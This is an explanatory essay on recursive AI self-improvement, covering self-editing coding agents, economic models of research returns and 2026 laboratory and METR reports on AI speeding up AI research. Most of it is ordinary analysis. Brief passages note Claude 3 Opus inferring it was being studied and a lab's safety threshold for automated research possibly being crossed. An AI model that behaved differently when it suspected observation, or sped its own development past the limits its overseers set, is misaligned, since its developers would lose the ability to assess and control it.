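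### Did the code have to be its own?

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had to be good at programming, but they did not need to know that they were editing themselves. Another model diagnosed each agent's failures and suggested a change. It wrote the suggestion like a request on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, in enough detail for any software engineer to carry it out.

The comparison runs cannot show whether an agent gained any advantage from editing its own code, because the improved agents that did so were also better programmers than the starting agent. To separate the effect of self-editing from that of programming skill, Zhang and colleagues would have had to ask an improved agent to edit a different agent of equal quality.

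The ignition test came closer to this, because the self-improved agent worked on its own code while the human-built agent worked on code that wasn't its own. The self-improved agent finished no higher, but the two agents also differed in design, so a difference in skill could have hidden any advantage from familiarity with the code.

Some hyperagents developed a kind of self-knowledge. They began keeping records of how earlier versions had scored and notes on what had gone wrong. One hyperagent recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced, so the next version should combine their strengths. An outside engineer could have used the same notes. Zhang and colleagues think such records help explain why the experienced meta agents did so well on a new task, though they did not test the records separately.

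Zhang and colleagues also separated experienced meta agents from the task agents they had developed alongside. When a meta agent kept its familiar task agent, the grader it built improved by 63 points, compared with 62 points when it had to start with the simple original task agent. Familiarity gave it almost no advantage, but neither task agent could grade mathematics at the start, so there may have been little in the familiar one that was useful to know.

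## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Nobody has yet run an experiment long enough to show whether improvement compounds when AI systems do all the research on AI. Economists and forecasters have studied the question indirectly by measuring how much human research went into past improvements. Progress will speed up if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements; otherwise it will slow down, however capable the machines already are.

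In 2013, Yudkowsky named returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue in Good's argument. An AI that works on AI research is reinvesting its intelligence, much as a company reinvests its profits, and the outcome depends on how much intelligence it gains in return. Good had written that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, either because ideas get harder to find or because research runs short of something else it needs.

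### A model of compounding research

Suppose a company has a fixed number of computer chips, and AI systems running on them do all its research on AI software. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of research each chip can do in a day, and let *I* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. The model assumes that

*S = I*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *r* is the returns to research, the number of times *S* doubles when *I* doubles once. Since AI does all the research, *I* grows at rate *S*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.

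The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

1. For *S* to double, *I* has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>.
2. Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before.
3. The AI systems now work twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

The table shows how much depends on *r*. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

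| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time taken, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as long | 85 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 months |

At *r* = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first took a month, software efficiency would become infinite in the fourth month.

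The infinite result is a fault of the model, which assumes that *r* never changes and that nothing takes any minimum time. By the model's twentieth doubling, AI systems would be doubling their own efficiency in about an hour, but training a leading model now takes months. There must also be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit. The result therefore means only that progress would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

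The model has no term for awareness, so *S* would be the same for a conscious system and an unconscious one that did equal work. A good self-model might well make an AI a better researcher. If it made the AI 20 percent more productive, every doubling would take about a sixth less time, but the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings would not change. Self-knowledge could turn a slowdown into an explosion only by raising *r*, which would mean that the difficulty of finding further improvements grew more slowly.

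### Measuring *r*

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort.

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table above, including the explosive one, although sceptics often cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The threshold for an explosion is *r* = 1, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson report an *r* of about 5 for the chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though they think this estimate may be somewhat high. At *r* = 5, each doubling takes about 15 percent more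 research than the one before. For the economy as a whole, income per person has grown more slowly than research effort, which implies an *r* below 1. Bloom's finding therefore leaves open which side of the threshold AI software is on.

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought cites a study of computer algorithms of all kinds that found a median improvement of 28 percent a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year over several decades, so *r* would be about 4. Eth and Davidson warn readers to take this estimate "with an especially large grain of salt", because the number of programmers is a poor measure of research on algorithms.

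Estimates for narrower fields use better data. The figures in the next table come from Forethought, except for the range for chess and the estimate for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects those two from other papers.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (allocating limited resources) | 1.1 | Not reported |
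| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.6 | Not reported |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | 3.5 | Not reported |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours an explosion, but the uncertainty is large. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives estimates on both sides of 1, and describes big problems with the measures of both research effort and progress. The figures for image recognition and language models define progress as a reduction in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. An explosion depends more directly on how much computing power the finished system needs to run, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

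Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates in both directions. Scaffolds and better prompting multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities count as progress even when existing tasks need no less computing power. Each of these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, so their best guess for recent AI software was about 1 to 4. But the researchers who made that progress had more computing power every year, which probably accounts for some of it. With hardware held fixed, Eth and Davidson lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2. Those values are the top and bottom rows of the first table, so the range includes both a rapid explosion and a process that takes 85 years to make the progress the explosion makes in a few months.

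They thought it "at least decently likely" that progress would accelerate once AI had automated all AI research. In another 2025 paper, written with two colleagues, Davidson put the chance at about 50 percent. These are personal judgements about evidence that could support either outcome, not calculations from similar cases.

Progress could be very fast for a while even without an explosion. The chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon perhaps millions. Forethought guesses that this increase in research labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took a month and *r* was 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times more efficient in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to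 the total yearly gain from software and hardware when they wrote.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Ten years of progress in one would be extraordinary, but still much slower than the popular claim predicts.

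### Three types of explosion

The simple model holds hardware fixed, but AI could also design and build better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* and expect them to start in the order shown. The chance in each row is for that loop and the ones above it working together.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
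|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹³ times |
| AI designs better chips | Many months to make enough of them | About 75% | A further 10⁶ times |
| AI and robots build more chips | Years to build a factory | About 90% | A further 10⁵ times |

A software explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops. The full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build everything in their own supply chain can double their output by doubling their number. Any improvement in the robots would then speed up growth, unless raw materials became much harder to get.

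The most likely kind of intelligence explosion would therefore be the slowest to start. Anyone who claims that superintelligence would arrive within days can rely only on the software loop, which Davidson and colleagues think is as likely to slow down as to speed up. Their percentages also leave out war, regulation and other ways people might interrupt the process.

The gains in the last column are less dramatic than they look, because computing power has to grow a great deal to make AI much more capable. In recent years, a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which counts gains from both hardware and software. At that rate, a ten-trillionfold gain from software amounts to about four such leaps. GPT-2 could barely hold a coherent conversation, so four more leaps from a system that could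 already do AI research might well be enough for superintelligence. But nobody knows whether the relationship between computing power and capability would hold that far.

### Experiments need compute

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI research that takes a lot of compute. If software improved while the number of chips stayed the same, a company could have a million AI researchers waiting to run experiments.

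Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. Cooks and ovens are complements, since a bakery with one oven soon gains nothing by hiring more cooks. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated whether thinking and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research.

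They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. At zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion. In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software explosion unless ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

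Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they can easily substitute compute for labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution, based on 27 observations of one company in one year, was 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

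But leading models also grew over the decade, and a realistic experiment may have to grow with them. So Whitfill and Wu's second version counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

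Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version, but adding the size of the leading models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version were right. For the second version, they had to estimate how much compute companies use for research, because companies don't publish it. They assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went on final training runs in 2024, which suggests a very different split.

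Forethought offers several reasons why compute might not hold AI researchers back. They could choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on scaffolds and prompts, which take little compute to test. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

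The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, better software also makes the leading models larger in effect. If useful experiments have to grow with those models, a company can run only as many as before. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if experiments stay at a fixed fraction of the leading models' size, researchers can run more of them from the start, but the number doesn't keep growing. To keep progress accelerating on the same chips, researchers would have to keep learning more from small experiments, or find kinds of research that need almost no experiments. AI researchers might manage this, but there are no data yet on how well they would do it.

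### Training takes time

A company cannot use a better design until it has trained a model with it, so if each training run takes three months, new generations of AI cannot arrive within days of each other. Forethought replies that developers choose how long to train. If an improvement made training 30 times more efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. As long as each run is shorter than the last, the time between generations could shrink towards zero.

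This reply seems sound over a few generations. Progress would still be slower, because efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make better models. Training length is at least partly a business decision, and a company whose model would be out of date in a month would have good reason to train faster. Researchers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for instance with a better scaffold. But in experiments on self-rewriting scaffolds, the gains mostly levelled off when the underlying model stayed the same, so such changes probably could not replace new training runs for long.

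### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research and that more copies can always make up for less ability. Tadepalli, of the research centre GovAI, objects that under the second assumption, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Some tasks are beyond a weaker researcher, however many copies work on them.

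Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the pace of research is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce must cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both, and the lower of the two determines the speed in the long run.

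The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, based on software efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. For capability, Tadepalli used the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed nearly half of the growth to better software and estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of task length automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, and the returns for capability are 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

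Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges of uncertainty, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. This figure measures how often the condition holds across the values that published research allows. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and adding those limits could only make an explosion less likely.

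In 80 percent of the draws, efficiency had the lower returns, so on this evidence the growth of the AI workforce would be a tighter limit than the tasks AI cannot do. This conclusion assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of research work, which is doubtful. A task can be hard to automate for reasons other than its length. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them with the essential work in between that is hard to specify. Test tasks have to be specified, so they can hardly include such work.

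Narayanan points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and teams. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because people expected writing code to be the slow part. However, if AI still needs people to do the remaining work, it has not automated all of AI research, so Narayanan's argument is mainly a reason to expect full automation to come later.

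### How close *r* is to 1

Whether *r* is slightly above or below 1 would make little difference over the first few doublings, so an estimate of 1.07, which narrowly favours an explosion, has much the same short-term implications as one just below 1. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take about 8 months at *r* = 1.07, 10 months at *r* = 1 and 14 months at *r* = 0.9. All three would seem very fast to people living through them. The difference becomes large only if the process continues for many more doublings, or if *r* is much further from 1.

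The value of *r* could easily be much further from 1. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that AI software becomes 1.5 to 10 times more efficient each year, depending on model size and what counts as software. If Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff is right, the lowest estimate implies an *r* of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.7. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

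### The feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Software efficiency, research staff and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* about 1. At that value, progress slows unless each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the amount of research done.

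Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For those points to double research output, each has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which is about 60 percent of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9 percent has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

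The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam links to their model, so they presumably disagree about the numbers to put into it.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarizes Naam's argument that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress will take exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas disagree on this point, though they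 too find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last and think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

As with chess ratings, whether returns appear to diminish depends heavily on the scale of the chart. Each extra point on the Epoch index takes about a sixth more effective compute, whatever the starting level. The curve flattens when compute is plotted in ordinary units, but the same data form a straight line when each step along the axis multiplies compute by ten. Neither chart settles whether an explosion would occur, because they show how much compute a point takes but not how much research it adds. Rising compute requirements would not prevent an explosion if each point increased research output by enough to produce the next.

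Naam's point about short tasks is stronger because it is about how much AI contributes to research, but it is mainly evidence about the present. The loop could be weak now because people still do most of the work that slows research down, and it could strengthen quickly as AI takes over that work. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

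The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this kind of change. Smith reports that Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. Patel thinks AI research has the same property, which is true of some of it. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new network design works well at full size may take a large training run.

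Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks where results are easy to check, which could produce a spurt of progress that then stalls. For example, if a routine already runs at half the speed the chip allows, AI can at most double its speed. They also consider a narrow explosion, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at tasks such as medicine or management, where good data may be scarce. Such a system would improve itself at an accelerating rate without becoming superintelligent.

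Outsiders cannot measure most of the data these models require. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI models for their own research, and very little on the training compute of AI models since 2024. They suggest that companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answers would be rough but would bear directly on whether compute limits research, which 27 observations from four companies could not settle.

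## Observation of AI laboratories

During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released internal figures on how much AI contributes to their research, and Anthropic let outside evaluators study its work for eleven weeks. These figures describe four different things that news reports often run together:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI completes without help
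- the speed of research, meaning how fast the company's models improve
- acceleration that feeds on itself, in which each improved model speeds up work on the next

Any of these can rise without the one below it rising. If AI writes all of a company's code but engineers spend the saved time checking it, research gets no faster. If a good tool doubles the speed of research once and the speed then stays there, no intelligence explosion follows.

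### A trial from 2025

In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit whose measurements of task length Tadepalli used, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI tools. The programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

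Those tools are now long out of date. Newer data from METR (2026) pointed towards a speed-up, but probably missed some of the work where AI helps most, because many programmers held back tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The programmers' mistaken impression in 2025 still matters, because much of the evidence from laboratories consists of employees' estimates of their own productivity.

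### Code

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was a few percent before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for jobs that people would previously have left undone. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so it probably would not have happened. Such fixes are useful and add a lot of code, but they may not speed up development of the next model.

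Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the eightfold figure is still informative. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies coding agents alone had more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's productivity. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

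Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading, under which Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

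Anthropic had a financial interest in how people received these numbers. Fortune (2026) noted that the company published them while preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Investors would like to hear that its models are speeding up its own research. But in the same document, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, which suggests that raising money was not its only aim.

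### Research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed on their own an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

A doubled completion rate does not double the speed of research. In a project of ten tasks that each take a person three hours, people would have about 23 hours of work left if agents completed 23 percent of it, and about 16 hours if agents completed 46 percent. The project would go about 1.4 times as fast as in March if checking the agents' work took no time and the agents gave no help with the rest. The mix of tasks could also have changed. Researchers may hand over harder problems as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may learn which problems suit the agents, which would exaggerate it.

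The agents' success rate also varied widely between kinds of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports these figures and quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development". If every project needs some inference code, the low success rate on those tasks may limit a project's speed more than the average rate does.

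OpenAI had also reported in September that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long the agents run, and that an agent can run all day without discovering anything. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it benefits when people think they are productive. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time about the dangers of faster progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

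Anthropic's most impressive results involve goals that someone else has set. The company tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic cautions against expecting a real training run to become 52 times faster.

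In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

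### Choosing experiments

Once agents can run experiments easily, research depends more on choosing good ones. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems of the kind AI laboratories work on. The model being tested only chooses the experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments and reports back for every model, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

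Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, measured by the experimental compute needed to reach their score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. By the same compute measure, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

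The final scores, by contrast, rose at a steady rate, doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a change in late 2025. Both results can be true because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy gains run out. An expert may use the last half of the compute to gain a point or two, so a model that does only slightly better overall can match the expert's final score with half the compute. Compute efficiency matters more for forecasting how fast research will go when compute is scarce, but it makes a modest improvement look dramatic.

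*TasteVal* gives the model a problem to start with, but choosing a problem also takes a good deal of scientific judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. On 92 pairs where experienced researchers had clear preferences, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent for human researchers.

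Anthropic tested Claude on a decision that falls between these two, what to do next in an investigation already under way. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. A second Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. Five months earlier, the figure for Opus 4.5 was 51 percent. The 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore more informative than the 64 percent itself.

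### The speed of research

None of this directly measures how fast the models are improving. The best attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

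METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

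This conclusion rests partly on the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models made that argument hard to maintain. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it was looking for.

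METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that guess and the estimated 1.9-fold speedup are both right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

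Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it might reasonably disagree. The change in benchmark scores is fairly well supported, but the estimate of how much of it is due to AI rests on a small team's judgement.

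Anthropic had conflicting incentives when reporting its rate of progress. It was about to sell shares, so it had reason to encourage talk of rapid progress. But its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress it had sustained before AI contributed much, and crossing that threshold would be unwelcome. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning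 threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

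Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to contradict this a month later. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in Google's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If improvements get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research to keep its models improving at the same rate. AI might supply much of that extra research while the trend still looks steady. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time was a case of AI helping to build its successor, but the effect would be too small to notice on a chart of capability. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely.

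The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is harder to interpret. Their indexes may contain different tests, and METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold depending on the analysis. The difference may also be real, since coding agents should help more where researchers' time is scarce than where everyone is waiting for a large training run. OpenAI's 46 percent is compatible with either result, because agents can complete many more tasks without speeding up the slowest part of the research.

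All three companies agree that AI writes a lot of their code and that people are still needed. They differ mainly on the speed of research, where the measurements are weakest. An outside team has examined only one of the three, so it would be premature to take either Anthropic or Google DeepMind as typical.

### Does the acceleration feed on itself?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its result is more important than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress:

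1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. AI is speeding up only the software, so software progress has to more than double to double the total. If software used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress, it would have to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these are about equally important and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
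3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers might need to work about ten times as fast just to keep up the new pace.

Cotra compares this acceleration to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but the 2025 trial is a reason not to rely on such reports. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

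The tenfold estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right and software previously provided half of all progress, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the second step would give only about a threefold gain. That step also assumes that researchers' work can partly make up for a lack of compute, which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates did not settle. METR's finding is some evidence for this assumption, unless the models achieve their gains by getting more out of each experiment, as Opus 5.5 does in *TasteVal*.

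A doubling in speed does not show that the acceleration is self-reinforcing. A laboratory that doubled its pace in October 2025 and then held it steady would have made two years of progress, at the old rate, by October 2026. A laboratory whose pace climbed steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate would have made the same progress but would still be accelerating. METR's interval for the average, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish these cases, and another year of data would be much more useful than a more precise estimate for this year.

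Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding gives some support to compounding, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic had described a bottleneck in its own work, where agents were producing code faster than people could review it. It now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which reduces the problem but still leaves many bugs for people to catch.

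In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop had about 60 percent of the strength needed to sustain itself. METR's finding makes it more plausible that the loop has strengthened since then, but it could also reflect a one-time gain from good coding agents, followed by faster but steady progress.

### The "self" in self-improvement

Nobody measured self-awareness in any of this work. The companies counted lines of code and completed tasks, METR compared benchmark scores, and Sherburn measured the use of compute. The models were all tools, or agents working towards goals people had set. Some kind of self-awareness might have helped them without anyone noticing, but the timing doesn't support the idea that self-awareness started the acceleration. Claude 3 Opus could already infer in 2024 that it was probably part of a study. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, when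 coding agents were becoming able to work for hours without help. That was about a year and a half after Claude 3 Opus was released.

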